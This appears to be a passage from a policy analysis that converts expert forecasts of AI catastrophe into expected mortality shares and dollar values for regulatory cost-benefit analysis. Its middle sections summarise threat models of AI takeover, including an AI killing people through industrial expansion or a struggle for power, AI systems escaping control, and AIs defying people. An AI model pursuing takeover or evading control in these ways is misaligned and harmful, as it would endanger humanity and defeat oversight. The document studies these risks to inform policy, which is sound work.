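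The groups also had different events in mind when they answered the broader question. When the researchers asked separately about each outcome by 2100, the skeptics' medians for the three routes to extinction added up to less than 0.1 percent, while their medians for very low well-being, from misuse or other causes, added up to 6.5 percent. The worried group's medians added up to 15.5 percent for extinction and 3 percent for very low well-being. A pooled probability for the broader question would therefore combine the skeptics' forecast, which is mostly of very low well-being, with the worried group's, which is mostly of extinction.

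### Deaths or dollars

Some definitions of catastrophe include any event that exceeds either a set number of deaths or a set monetary loss. Dividing the monetary threshold by the death threshold gives the price per life at which the two would be equally bad. If that price is far from the value of a statistical life (VSL) of $14.2 million, the definition puts very unequal harms in the same category.

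*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, a survey in several rounds in which participants see one another's anonymous answers and can revise their own. The study covered 24 kinds of AI risk, and the experts rated those within their own fields. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or an intangible harm on the scale of a civilization. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm by late 2030 if no one took new measures against AI risks. The highest estimate was 21.5 percent, for AI with dangerous capabilities.

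At the Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life, a million deaths are equivalent to $14.2 trillion, which is 142 times the $100 billion listed beside them. At the same value, $100 billion is equivalent to about 7,000 deaths. The next level down, "severe", has upper limits of 1 million deaths and $10 billion, which implies $10,000 a life.

The scale in MIT FutureTech's study covers ten kinds of harm, including damage to privacy and democracy, and experts were to choose the highest level that any of the ten reached. A $100 billion fraud in which nobody died would therefore count as catastrophic. The experts put the chance of catastrophe from false or misleading information at 12.8 percent, but that figure does not show how many of them were thinking of a million deaths.

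Saeri and colleagues warn that the descriptions at each level may not be equivalent, and suggest that an authoritarian lock-in might belong with more than 100 million deaths rather than 1 million. They also think some experts may have focused on financial harm because it was easier to quantify. Their pilot test used a threshold of $10 billion, but some of the risks already cost more than that each year, so they raised it to $100 billion. The change left a gap, so a loss of $50 billion doesn't fit any level.

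This is unfortunate because the study estimates probabilities with and without new safeguards, which regulators need and other surveys rarely provide. With "pragmatic" measures, the estimated chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities fell by about 10 percentage points, to 12 percent. That reduction is worth $1.42 trillion if the catastrophe is exactly a million deaths, but $10 billion if it is a $100 billion loss.

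The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 expert panel asked about the chance of an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62 percent chance, the median superforecaster 70 percent, and the median member of the public 35 percent. Fifty deaths come to $0.71 billion at the value of a statistical life (VSL), so the damage threshold is about 141 times the death threshold in monetary terms. Respondents most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Either could kill a few dozen people with little financial damage, or cause enormous financial damage without killing anyone. A 62 percent chance of an event that just meets the death threshold is an expected loss of about $0.44 billion, compared with about $62 billion for one that just meets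 the damage threshold.

State legislators have come much closer to the value of a statistical life. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk partly as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. New York's RAISE Act, as signed that December, used 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion. Amendments that the governor had made a condition of signing replaced that definition with one modeled on California's, including its threshold of 50.

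| Definition | Deaths | Money | Implied price per death | Deaths valued at $14.2 million each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues, "catastrophic" | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 | $14.2 trillion |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 panel | 50 | $100 billion | $2 billion | $0.71 billion |
| California's SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act as amended | 50 | $1 billion | $20 million | $0.71 billion |
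| New York's RAISE Act as first signed | 100 | $1 billion | $10 million | $1.42 billion |

The resemblance between the state laws and the VSL may be a coincidence. Both laws count a serious injury the same as a death, which no agency would do in a cost-benefit analysis. Legislators also need equivalent thresholds less than economists do, because they are deciding which dangers a developer must plan for, and it does no harm if one threshold is easier to reach.

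An agency also cannot use the panel's 62 percent as the probability of a catastrophe as California's SB 53 defines it, even though both definitions use 50 deaths. The law covers only harm from a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. An ordinary software error that shut down a hospital network might therefore count under the panel's definition but not under the law. A $5 billion theft by an unsupervised model would fall far short of the panel's financial threshold but could easily exceed California's if the loss counted as property.

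### What pooling rules can fix

Once the estimates cover the same outcome, cause and period, an analyst can pool them in three common ways. The mean is the sum of the probabilities divided by the number of people. The median is the middle estimate. The geometric mean of odds converts each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplies the odds of all *n* people, takes the *n*th root and converts the result back into a probability. Rosenberg and colleagues used this method to combine two people's forecasts of 15 and 31.5 percent, which gave 22.2 percent. The ordinary mean is 23.3 percent, so the choice between the two methods makes little difference when forecasts are similar.

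The choice of averaging method matters a great deal when people disagree by orders of magnitude. The 22 final forecasts of existential catastrophe by 2100 in the adversarial collaboration ranged from 0.0001 to 55 percent. Their mean is 11.9 percent, their median 2.2 percent and their geometric mean of odds 1.2 percent. Using the mean would give a regulation ten times the estimated benefit that using the geometric mean of odds would, even though the people, endpoint and date are the same.

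There is a good argument for using the mean in cost-benefit analysis. If everyone agrees on the harm, the benefit calculated from the mean probability equals the average of the benefits each person would calculate. But the people with high estimates largely determine the mean. In this group, replacing every skeptic's forecast with zero would lower it only from 11.9 to 11.7 percent.

The geometric mean of odds gives very low forecasts much more influence than the mean or median does, and a single forecast of zero would make the pooled estimate zero. Two of the skeptics gave 0.0001 percent, and one of them said they had revised the number of zeros with "very little in the way of logic". If both had given 0.01 percent instead, the geometric mean would have been 1.8 percent rather than 1.2 percent, while the median would have stayed the same and the mean would barely have changed.

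Extreme answers have little effect on the median, but it can be unstable when a group splits into two camps. Here it falls between the skeptics' highest forecast, 2 percent, and the worried group's lowest, 2.4 percent. Removing the skeptics' two lowest forecasts would raise it to 5.7 percent.

Medians also can't be reliably added or subtracted across outcomes. The survey of outcomes by 2100 had 11 categories, including "other", which were meant to be mutually exclusive and to cover every possibility, but the skeptics' medians add up to only 78 percent. Subtracting the median for extinction from the median for extinction or disempowerment could likewise give a figure far from the probability of survivable disempowerment, even if the same people had answered both questions coherently. Means avoid this problem, as long as everyone answers every question.

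All three rules preserve the basic inequalities. If each person thinks extinction is no more likely than mass death, the pooled probability of extinction will be no higher than that of mass death. But the rules can't resolve a conflict that comes from asking different people, or turn a forecast of one outcome into a forecast of another.

The mean also depends on who is in the group. The institute recruited equal numbers of worried people and skeptics to study their disagreement, so the even split is not evidence of which side is more likely to be right. If a fifth of the participants had come from the worried side, and the average within each side had stayed the same, the mean would have been about 5 percent instead of 11.9 percent.

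## Converting each outcome into expected deaths

Estimates of different outcomes can go into one calculation if an analyst first converts each of them into deaths. A natural scale for this is the expected mortality share. The analyst lists the ways things could turn out, multiplies the probability of each by its mortality share (the fraction of people it would kill), and adds up the results:

**expected mortality share = sum over all outcomes of probability × mortality share**

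Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that AI kills everyone, an 8 percent chance that it kills a fifth of humanity, and a 90 percent chance that it kills nobody. The expected mortality share is 2% × 1 + 8% × 0.2, or 3.6 percent. If everyone is equally exposed, this is also the average person's chance of dying, which the benefit formula uses. An outcome in which people lose control of their future but stay alive adds nothing to the total, however bad it is.

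Published forecasts rarely come with a complete list like this, so the analyst has to fill in what the forecasters left out.

### Starting from death thresholds

The 2022 tournament produced exceedance probabilities, meaning the chances that deaths pass a stated threshold. For AI by 2100, Hadshar gives the AI experts' medians as 12 percent for the death of more than a tenth of humanity and 3 percent for extinction. Subtracting one from the other leaves 9 percent for disasters that kill more than a tenth of people but not everyone. The medians don't show how many people would die in those disasters, but the two extremes give bounds:

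- If they kill barely more than a tenth of humanity, the expected mortality share is 3% × 1 + 9% × 0.1, or 3.9 percent.
- If they kill nearly everyone, it is 3% + 9%, or 12 percent.

The superforecasters' medians were 2.13 and 0.38 percent, so their bounds are 0.56 and 2.13 percent.

Adding a percentage point to the probability of extinction raises the lower bound by 0.9 points, while adding a point to the probability of mass death raises it by only 0.1. The upper bound depends only on the probability of mass death. The tournament's argument over whether AI could kill the last people in the Sahara can therefore change the lower bound a great deal without affecting the upper one.

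One more threshold would narrow the range considerably. If the experts had also given a 6 percent chance that more than half of humanity dies, the bounds would be 5.1 and 9 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute's published summary of its 2026 panel includes only the 10 percent threshold, which leaves a tenfold range. The experts' 10 percent estimate for rapid progress converts to between 1 and 10 percent, and their 2 percent estimate for slow progress converts to between 0.2 and 2 percent.

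These bounds have two weaknesses. First, they rely on subtracting medians. Three forecasters might give mass death probabilities of 5, 12 and 40 percent, and extinction probabilities of 3, 0 and 30 percent, respectively. Their medians are 12 and 3 percent, the same as the tournament experts', so the calculation again gives a lower bound of 3.9 percent. But averaging the three forecasters' individual lower bounds gives 11.8 percent. An agency that wanted an expected value would need each forecaster's answers to both questions.

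The other weakness is that the calculation leaves out every disaster that kills less than a tenth of humanity. The experts' answers allow an expected mortality share as high as 20.8 percent, but that would require AI to be certain to kill almost a tenth of humanity even when nothing worse happened. That is implausible, but even a 10 percent chance that AI kills 400 million people would add half a percentage point, which is small next to the experts' 3.9 percent but would nearly double the superforecasters' 0.56 percent.

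Disasters that kill about a million people add little to the expected share of the world's population killed. The highest probability of catastrophe that Saeri and colleagues report is 21.5 percent. If every such catastrophe killed exactly a million people, it would add less than 0.003 percentage points to that share.

### Starting from an AI takeover

To convert a forecast of AI takeover into expected deaths, an analyst needs an estimate of the share of people who would die. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the fall of 2025, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guessed that a takeover would kill about 50 percent of living people on average and have about a 25 percent chance of causing extinction. He described the notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative, but they are useful because he breaks the total down by cause.

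The largest cause is industrial expansion. AI systems that had taken over might build so much, so quickly, that they boiled the oceans or dismantled the biosphere. Greenblatt thinks this would kill everyone unless the AI had some reason to keep people alive, but a very weak reason could be enough. Sheltering humanity would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and reduce the resources the AI could eventually reach by well under a billionth. He puts the chance that the AI would have a strong enough reason at about 85 percent. It might care slightly about people, or others (he suggests aliens, among more exotic possibilities) might compensate it for sparing them.

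Slight motivation might still fail because the AI is impatient, is locked in a race with other AIs, or never gets around to such a small priority. Greenblatt puts the chance of such a failure at 20 percent, which leaves a chance of 0.85 × 0.80, or about 70 percent, that the AI has slight motivation and that it works. After small adjustments, he arrives at a 25 percent chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15 percent chance that it kills everyone. On average, about 30 percent of people die from this cause: 15 percentage points from extinction, 7 from other cases with a large death toll, and about 7 from cases with a smaller one.

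The takeover itself could also be deadly. Killing people might help an AI win or keep power, and earlier failed attempts by other AIs could kill many more. Greenblatt guesses that if industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction, the struggle for power kills 25 percent of people on average, with a 5 percent chance of extinction. He expects weaker AI systems to kill a larger share, because it would be harder for them to win without doing so.

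The smallest contributor is an AI that actively wants people dead, or wants to do something equally bad to them. Training might give an AI strange preferences about humans, since its training data is full of material about them. Greenblatt estimates an 8 percent chance that this kills many people and a 4 percent chance that it kills everyone.

Greenblatt combines the causes into a 25 percent chance of extinction and a 75 percent chance of a lesser outcome in which about 35 percent of people die. Expected deaths are then 25% + 75% × 35%, or about 51 percent of people. This is reasonably consistent with the figures for the separate causes. If the three causes are independent and kill 29, 25 and about 7 percent of people, the share who survive is 0.71 × 0.75 × 0.93, or about 50 percent, so about 50 percent die.

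In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he later raised the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity to perhaps 35 percent, and the chance of something like extinction to perhaps 25 percent. If the rest of his breakdown stayed the same, expected deaths would be a little under 60 percent of humanity.

### How many people a takeover would kill

Some researchers think a takeover would kill nearly everyone. Nate Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI truly indifferent to humanity would destroy all sentient life that originated on Earth. Greenblatt largely agrees, but the two disagree about how likely an AI is to care a little about humanity and whether that would help.

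*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that slight concern for people probably wouldn't help, because an AI's other preferences would distort it. Humans who want to preserve nature might still edit out the parasites if they could, and an AI that wanted to preserve humans might edit people to suit itself. This is partly a disagreement about words, because Greenblatt counts people as dead if an AI rewires them into very different people without their consent.

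A commenter on Greenblatt's notes raised the more basic objection that an AI with a slight preference for keeping humans might always find a better use for the resources. In the same way, a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents spends the whole budget on peaches instead of putting 1 percent of it into apples. Greenblatt replied that he meant a willingness to give up a little for people's sake, and that humans have it, since even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. But humans are only one example, and it's unclear whether AI systems would turn out the same way.

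John Clark Levin, who responded to Greenblatt on the forum LessWrong in 2026, reaches a higher death toll by a different argument. Levin expects either relatively few deaths or nearly total ones. He argues that people who saw the oceans starting to boil would fight back, and an AI would then either lose or exterminate them. Hospitals, armies and power grids keep deaths low until they fail, and then deaths can rise very suddenly. Levin also compares a takeover to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, but about half of those that kill anyone kill everyone on board. He adds that an AI might not weigh its options as coolly as Greenblatt supposes, since current systems that defy people often seem to do so in a confused or malicious state.

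The airliner comparison is the weakest of these arguments. An airliner's passengers are all in the same crash, but people live on every continent, some of them very far from anything an AI would want. Past wars and plagues have usually killed only part of a population. The argument about resistance is stronger because it gives a reason why a partial extermination would be unstable.

Levin gives a 29 percent chance of extinction or near-extinction, with a few people perhaps kept as if in a zoo, an 8 percent chance that between 1 and 99 percent of humanity dies, and a 63 percent chance that less than 1 percent dies. Levin says this makes expected deaths in a takeover about 89 percent of humanity. This figure is right only if every takeover kills at least 1 percent of people. If the middle outcome kills half of humanity on average, expected deaths over all outcomes are 29% + 4%, or 33 percent,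 and dividing by the 37 percent chance of the two deadlier outcomes gives 89 percent. But if takeovers that killed almost nobody made up 10 of the 63 percentage points, expected deaths in a takeover would be 33 ÷ 47, or about 70 percent.

If Levin is right about how the risk is divided between extinction and lesser catastrophes, it makes little difference whether the endpoint is extinction or mass death. In Levin's estimates, extinction or near-extinction is at least 78 percent as likely as the death of more than a tenth of humanity. For the tournament's AI experts, the corresponding figure is 25 percent.

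### Takeover and disempowerment

The AI researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed gave a median probability of 5 percent for extinction or permanent disempowerment. If an analyst treats that as the probability of a takeover, Greenblatt's 50 percent gives an expected mortality share of 2.5 percent, and Levin's 89 percent gives 4.45 percent. If a takeover kills everyone, the share is 5 percent. The disagreement about how deadly a takeover would be therefore changes the result by no more than a factor of two, much less than the disagreement about how likely a catastrophe is.

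However, the multiplication wrongly treats the survey's endpoint and a takeover as the same thing. Greenblatt's definition of a takeover excludes cases where a human group controls the AI systems, and cases where AIs gain power by trading with people and largely keeping their side of the bargain. Gradual disempowerment could therefore happen without a takeover, and perhaps without any deaths. Some respondents might also count a dictator using obedient AI to rule forever as disempowerment.

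The survey's 5 percent also includes extinction by other routes, such as a virus designed with AI's help. Everyone dies in those cases, so applying Greenblatt's 50 percent to them would count only half the deaths. Suppose a researcher's 5 percent consists of 2 points for extinction through human misuse, 2 for a takeover and 1 for a gradual, bloodless loss of control. Applying Greenblatt's 50 percent only to the takeover gives an expected mortality share of 2% + 2% × 0.5, or 3 percent, whereas applying it to the full 5 percent would give 2.5 percent. The survey answer alone could mean anything from almost zero, if the researcher had only peaceful disempowerment in mind, to 5 percent.

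Estimates of AI control can be much higher than estimates of human extinction. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) looked at historical analogies for the arrival of superhuman AI, such as the effects of human intelligence and of corporations. Averages across the analogies were about 0.03 to 4 percent for human extinction by 2070 and about 16 to 26 percent for AI control over the resources that people now hold. Multiplying the second range by a takeover's death toll would be a mistake, since AI systems could control a quarter of the world's resources without having taken over.

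### Separate forecasts from one person

An analyst can avoid much of this guesswork if one person gives separate probabilities for AI taking control, death and a ruined future, as Paul Christiano did in 2023. His numbers are mainly of historical interest because AI has changed so much since then, but they show how much one person's probabilities for these outcomes can differ.

Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 percent. Of this, 15 points were for systems that humans build and 7 for later systems that AIs build. He put the chance that most people die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, meaning AI that makes human labor obsolete, at 20 percent. And he put the chance that humanity irreversibly ruins its future in the same ten years at 46 percent. The parts fit together as follows:

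| Outcome | Probability | Of which most people die within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 11% |
| Most people die for another reason, such as a more destructive war | 9% | 9% |
| The future is ruined in some other way, such as a permanent dystopia | 15% | None |
| Total | 46% | 20% |

Christiano used "most" to mean more than half. He added that his 20 percent figure was fairly close to his estimate of the average fraction of people killed, so it can serve directly as an expected mortality share. Without that remark, a 20 percent chance that more than half of humanity dies would be compatible with an expected mortality share anywhere from 10 to 60 percent.

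An analyst who mistook the 46 percent for a chance of death would more than double the estimate of expected deaths. Multiplying the 22 percent chance of a takeover by Greenblatt's 50 percent would give 11 percent and miss almost half of the deaths, because Christiano expected nearly as many from wars and other disasters as from takeovers. He wouldn't have described the deaths in those other disasters as "from AI", though he thought AI would hasten the disasters by speeding up technological change. An agency would have to decide whether a rule on AI could prevent those disasters.

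Christiano's ratio of 11 points out of 22 is the chance that a takeover kills most people within ten years, and some takeovers might kill them later. Greenblatt's 50 percent is an average death toll, so Christiano's ratio doesn't confirm it.

Christiano warned readers not to rely on these estimates. He said his answer to the same question might be 33 percent one day and 66 percent another, and that only the 15 percent estimate had much to do with his work. His numbers also assumed that people would try to prevent a takeover. Without that effort, he thought the chance that AI systems built by humans would take over was more like 50 percent than 15. An agency therefore needs to know which precautions a forecaster has already assumed. If the forecaster expected the rule the agency is evaluating, the estimate understates the baseline risk.

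The next table converts these estimates to the common scale. The last column applies each one to a constant US population of 340 million, assuming Americans die at the same rate as everyone else.

| Estimate | Expected mortality share | Expected American deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament AI experts, by 2100 | 3.9% to 12% | 13 to 41 million |
| Tournament superforecasters, by 2100 | 0.56% to 2.13% | 1.9 to 7.2 million |
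| 2026 expert panel, rapid progress, by 2100 | 1% to 10% | 3.4 to 34 million |
| 2026 expert panel, slow progress, by 2100 | 0.2% to 2% | 0.7 to 6.8 million |
| AI researchers' 5%, if half of people die | 2.5% | 8.5 million |
| AI researchers' 5%, if 89% of people die | 4.45% | 15 million |
| Christiano in 2023, within ten years of powerful AI | About 20% | About 68 million |

The first four rows leave out disasters below the 10 percent threshold, and the periods differ, so the rows still can't be averaged.

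### From a small cut in risk to $646 billion

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley have carried a calculation of this kind all the way to dollars. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, even if future generations count for nothing. Their calculation runs as follows:

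1. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people.
2. They take Ord's estimates for the next century: 10 percent for existential catastrophe from AI, 3 percent for existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics, and 5 percent for a full-scale nuclear war. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95), or about 17 percent.
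3. Spread evenly over ten decades, 17 percent a century is about 1.85 percent a decade.
4. World population should stay below 9 billion until 2035, so a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of humanity. If everyone is equally exposed, an American's chance of dying in one this decade is at least 5/9 × 1.85%, or about 1 percent. That is roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.
5. They propose a set of measures that would cost less than $400 billion over the decade and, in their judgment, reduce the chance of a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.
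6. That lowers each American's risk by about 0.055 points. Across 330 million people, it saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
7. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
8. If all the benefit arrives at the end of the decade, discounting at 7 percent a year reduces it to $646 billion.

On deliberately cautious assumptions, the benefit is about 1.6 times the cost. Shulman and Thornley think a cut in risk of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. With that cut, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3 percent, the benefit is $8.05 trillion, or about 20 times the cost.

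The 17 percent in the second step is not used to calculate the $646 billion. It only makes a cut of 0.1 percentage points more believable, by implying that the cut would remove about a twentieth of the decade's risk. Shulman and Thornley support the 0.1 points with a thought experiment. They think that the measures would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least 1 in 1,000 of the worlds that fit present evidence. That seems plausible, but it is a judgment that an agency would have to defend.

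The $646 billion also doesn't measure the value of an AI rule, because most of the spending would go to pandemic defenses and only up to $10 billion to AI safety and governance. On the same assumptions, that $10 billion would pay for itself if it cut the decade's risk of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000.

### Whether Ord's catastrophes kill 5 billion people

Shulman and Thornley treat Ord's 10 percent estimate for AI as the chance of an event that kills at least 5 billion people, although his definition doesn't require any deaths. *The best way so far to explain AI risk* reprints pages from *The Precipice* in which Ord describes an AI system seizing control of the world and then writes, "Such an outcome needn't involve the extinction of humanity."

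So Ord's estimates don't imply that the risk of 5 billion deaths is "at least" 17 percent. His figure also understates that risk in one way, because it leaves out disasters from which humanity recovers, as Shulman and Thornley point out for pandemics.

The effect on expected deaths may be fairly small. If each of Ord's AI catastrophes kills five-ninths of humanity, the expected share of people killed over the century is 10% × 5/9, or 5.6 percent. If the catastrophes are all takeovers and Greenblatt is right that half of people die in one on average, the share is 5 percent. With Levin's figure it is 8.9 percent. Five-ninths is a poor description of most takeovers, which might kill everyone or hardly anyone, but it could be close to the average, which determines expected deaths. Five-ninths would be much too high if most of Ord's 10 percent were for peaceful disempowerment.

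The nuclear part of the estimate has a similar problem. Shulman and Thornley assume that any full-scale nuclear war would kill at least 5 billion people. They cite an estimate of 5.5 billion deaths from famine after a war between the US and Russia, but that figure is an average, so some of these wars would kill fewer people. Shulman himself expects a less severe nuclear winter, though he still expects billions of deaths.

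### Whether Americans die at the world rate

The calculation also assumes that Americans are exactly as likely to die as everyone else, which Shulman and Thornley state but don't argue for. This has to be true if everyone dies, but if nearly half of humanity survives, the American death rate could be almost anything, because so few of the world's people are American.

The rate could be higher because the United States would be a main target in a nuclear war, and an AI system trying to seize power might have to deal with the American government and military first. It could also be lower, because the country's wealth and large grain harvests might help it do better than most in a famine, and its strong drug industry might get it vaccines sooner in a pandemic.

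The cautious version of the calculation holds only if the error in the assumed American death rate is moderate. The benefit falls below $400 billion if Americans die at less than about 62 percent of the world rate. At that threshold, a catastrophe that killed five-ninths of humanity would kill about 34 percent of Americans. If it killed every American, the benefit would be about $1.17 trillion.

If Americans died at half the world rate in every disaster short of extinction, the tournament experts' lower bound for the expected share of Americans killed would fall only from 3.9 to 3.45 percent, because most of it comes from extinction. The upper bound would fall from 12 to 7.5 percent.

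## Putting a dollar value on catastrophic deaths

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is estimated mostly from small risks that workers take on individually, whereas an AI catastrophe could threaten everyone at once. Whether the VSL is still appropriate in that case depends mainly on how much of the danger a rule would remove.

### Why the VSL fails for a total loss

At a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $14.2 million, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth about $4.8 quadrillion. That is roughly 160 years of national output, so Americans could not pay that much to save themselves. Martin and Pindyck (2020) found the same problem with older figures in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*. A VSL of $9 to $10 million put the value of the population at about $3 quadrillion, nearly four times the country's expected output over the next 40 years.

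Someone who would pay $1,420 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of death doesn't have $14.2 million to escape certain death. Martin and Pindyck cite a study by Hugonnier and colleagues that used the health spending of about 8,000 people. It estimated that the value of a statistical life (VSL) was about $8.4 million, but that people would pay only about $447,000 to avoid certain death.

The 2003 Circular warns that the VSL does not apply to "very large reductions in individual risks". Broughel quotes this passage in *Rethinking the Value of Life* and dismisses it as semantics, because an agency that expects to save two lives just doubles the VSL, whatever it says about small risks. He is right about the arithmetic, but the distinction between small and large risk reductions still matters because it determines whether each person could afford their share of the cost.

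Martin and Pindyck's equations show where the multiplication starts to go wrong. They assume that the VSL is seven times a person's lifetime consumption. (The Department of Transportation's $14.2 million is about six times, if an average American consumes $56,000 a year for another 40 years.) Suppose also that an extra dollar is worth a quarter as much to someone who consumes twice as much. The share of lifetime consumption that a person would give up to remove a probability of death *p* is then:

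**share = 7*p* / (1 + 7*p*)**

Multiplying the risk by the VSL gives simply 7*p*. The two answers compare as follows:

| Chance of death removed | Risk × VSL, as a share of lifetime consumption | Martin and Pindyck's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04% (4 in 10,000) | 0.28% | 0.28% |
| 1% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 5% | 35% | 26% |
| 10% | 70% | 41% |
| 100% | 700% | 88% |

The error is too small to matter for a risk cut of 4 in 10,000, or for Shulman and Thornley's cut of about 5.5 in 10,000. At $14.2 million per statistical life, the smaller cut is worth $5,680 to each person, or $1.93 trillion across the country. It is larger than the yearly risks in most wage studies, but if it accrues over ten years, it is 0.4 in 10,000 a year, well within their range.

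An agency would badly overestimate the value of removing the whole risk if it used simple multiplication. The answers from the tournament's AI experts are consistent with an expected mortality share of up to 12 percent. Simple multiplication puts the value of removing that risk at 84 percent of everyone's lifetime consumption, while the formula puts it at 46 percent.

The remaining level of danger matters less. The more likely people are to die, the less reason they have to save their money, so the value of a statistical life (VSL) rises with the risk they already face. If money is worth nothing to the dead, a 10 percent chance of death raises the VSL by about 11 percent.

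### How much to spend against extinction

In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) calculates how much of its income a country should spend to make extinction by AI less likely. He starts with Covid-19. The United States gave up nearly 4 percent of its gross domestic product (GDP) in response to a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3 percent, and many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. Jones admits there is little reason to think 4 percent was the right amount.

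In his model, a typical person with income *y* spends *x* on reducing the risk and consumes the rest, *c*. At the end of the period, everyone dies with probability δ(*x*), which falls as spending rises. Those who survive enjoy the rest of their lives, worth *V*. The person maximizes u(*c*) + (1 − δ(*x*))β*V*, where u is the satisfaction from consumption and β discounts the future. At the best level of spending:

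**u′(*c*) = −δ′(*x*)β*V***

The left side is the satisfaction lost by consuming one dollar less. The right side is the gain from spending that dollar on a better chance of survival. If *s* is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, the condition becomes:

***s*/(1 − *s*) = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of life**

Jones suggests a cautious value for each factor:

- Effectiveness is the percentage fall in the risk when spending rises by 1 percent. He uses 0.01, so 1 percent more spending would lower a risk of 1 percent to 0.9999 percent.
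- The risk of extinction is 1 percent over the next two decades.
- The value of life is $10 million, or about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year.

Multiplying 0.01 by 1 percent by 180 gives 1.8 percent, and Jones concludes that spending at least 1.8 percent of GDP is probably right.

Jones's full model assumes a baseline risk of 1 percent after ten years, of which spending can remove at most half. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that avoidable part. Under these assumptions, he finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade. That share falls to 8.3 percent if the risk is 0.5 percent, or if a life is worth only $5 million. It is 16.9 percent if the danger is five years away and 10.2 percent if it is 20 years away.

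Jones also ran 10 million simulations with the risk anywhere from 0 to 2 percent and a wide range of values for the other assumptions. Optimal spending on reducing the risk averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in about 65 percent of the simulations, but zero in a third of them, mostly because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it.

However, these percentages look much too high given Jones's own value of life. Someone who gave up 15.8 percent of $56,000 a year for ten years would pay about $88,000. In his model, that spending lowers the chance of extinction from 1 percent to about 0.67 percent. This is about $27 million per expected death prevented, compared with the $10 million value the model places on a life.

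The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption but compares it with ten years of spending as if it were one year's. The shortcut has the same problem. It justifies spending 0.01 × 1% × $10 million, or $1,000 per person in total, which is 1.8 percent of one year's consumption but only 0.18 percent a year over a decade. With consistent units, optimal spending in the baseline is zero, and spending becomes worthwhile only when the risk exceeds about 2.4 percent. These figures come from a January 2025 draft. In the version published later that year, Jones still concludes that spending at least 1 percent of GDP annually is justified in most scenarios.

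Reducing the risk may still be a good investment. The baseline assumes that spending a whole year's GDP cuts the risk by only a quarter of a percentage point. Shulman and Thornley think that less than $400 billion could cut the risk of a somewhat different catastrophe by 0.1 points, which would make each point well over ten times cheaper. Nobody has measured how effective such spending is, and whether it is worthwhile depends on that at least as much as on the value of life.

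Jones's model puts a dollar value only on extinction. An agency couldn't use the tournament's 12 percent estimate in the model, because most of that probability is for disasters with survivors. It could instead use the expected share of people killed, since the person in the model cares only about their own survival. But survivors may lose much of their income, which the model leaves out.

The model also holds the value of life at today's level, although AI could make people much richer before any catastrophe. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times a person's yearly consumption. If consumption doubled, the dollar value would rise to 2.2 or 4.3 times its present level, depending on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption diminishes. Empirical studies that Martin and Pindyck cite suggest that the VSL would rise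 much less, by 40 to 50 percent. An agency that expects rapid growth would therefore have to defend the value of life it uses.

### When a catastrophe also makes survivors poorer

In their full model, Martin and Pindyck include two kinds of disaster, which strike randomly and independently. One kills some of the population and leaves the survivors' consumption unchanged, while the other makes everyone poorer but kills nobody. For each kind, they calculate society's willingness to pay, meaning the largest share of consumption that people would permanently give up to remove the threat.

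In the lower-risk case, a pandemic strikes every 50 years on average and typically kills about 4 percent of people, as the 1918 flu did. An economic contraction strikes about every 13 years and cuts consumption by about 12 percent. People would give up around 10 percent of consumption to eliminate the pandemics and 23 percent to eliminate the contractions.

People would pay less to eliminate both threats than 33 percent of their consumption, the sum of the two separate figures. Martin and Pindyck prove that the joint figure must be below 10% + 23% − (10% × 23%), or 30.7 percent, partly because someone who has already given up 23 percent of their consumption has less left to give. Each threat also makes the other worse, since people who expect to be poorer suffer more from any further loss. About 40 percent of what people would pay to avoid pandemics is due to the threat of contractions, so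 removing that threat would make pandemic prevention less valuable.

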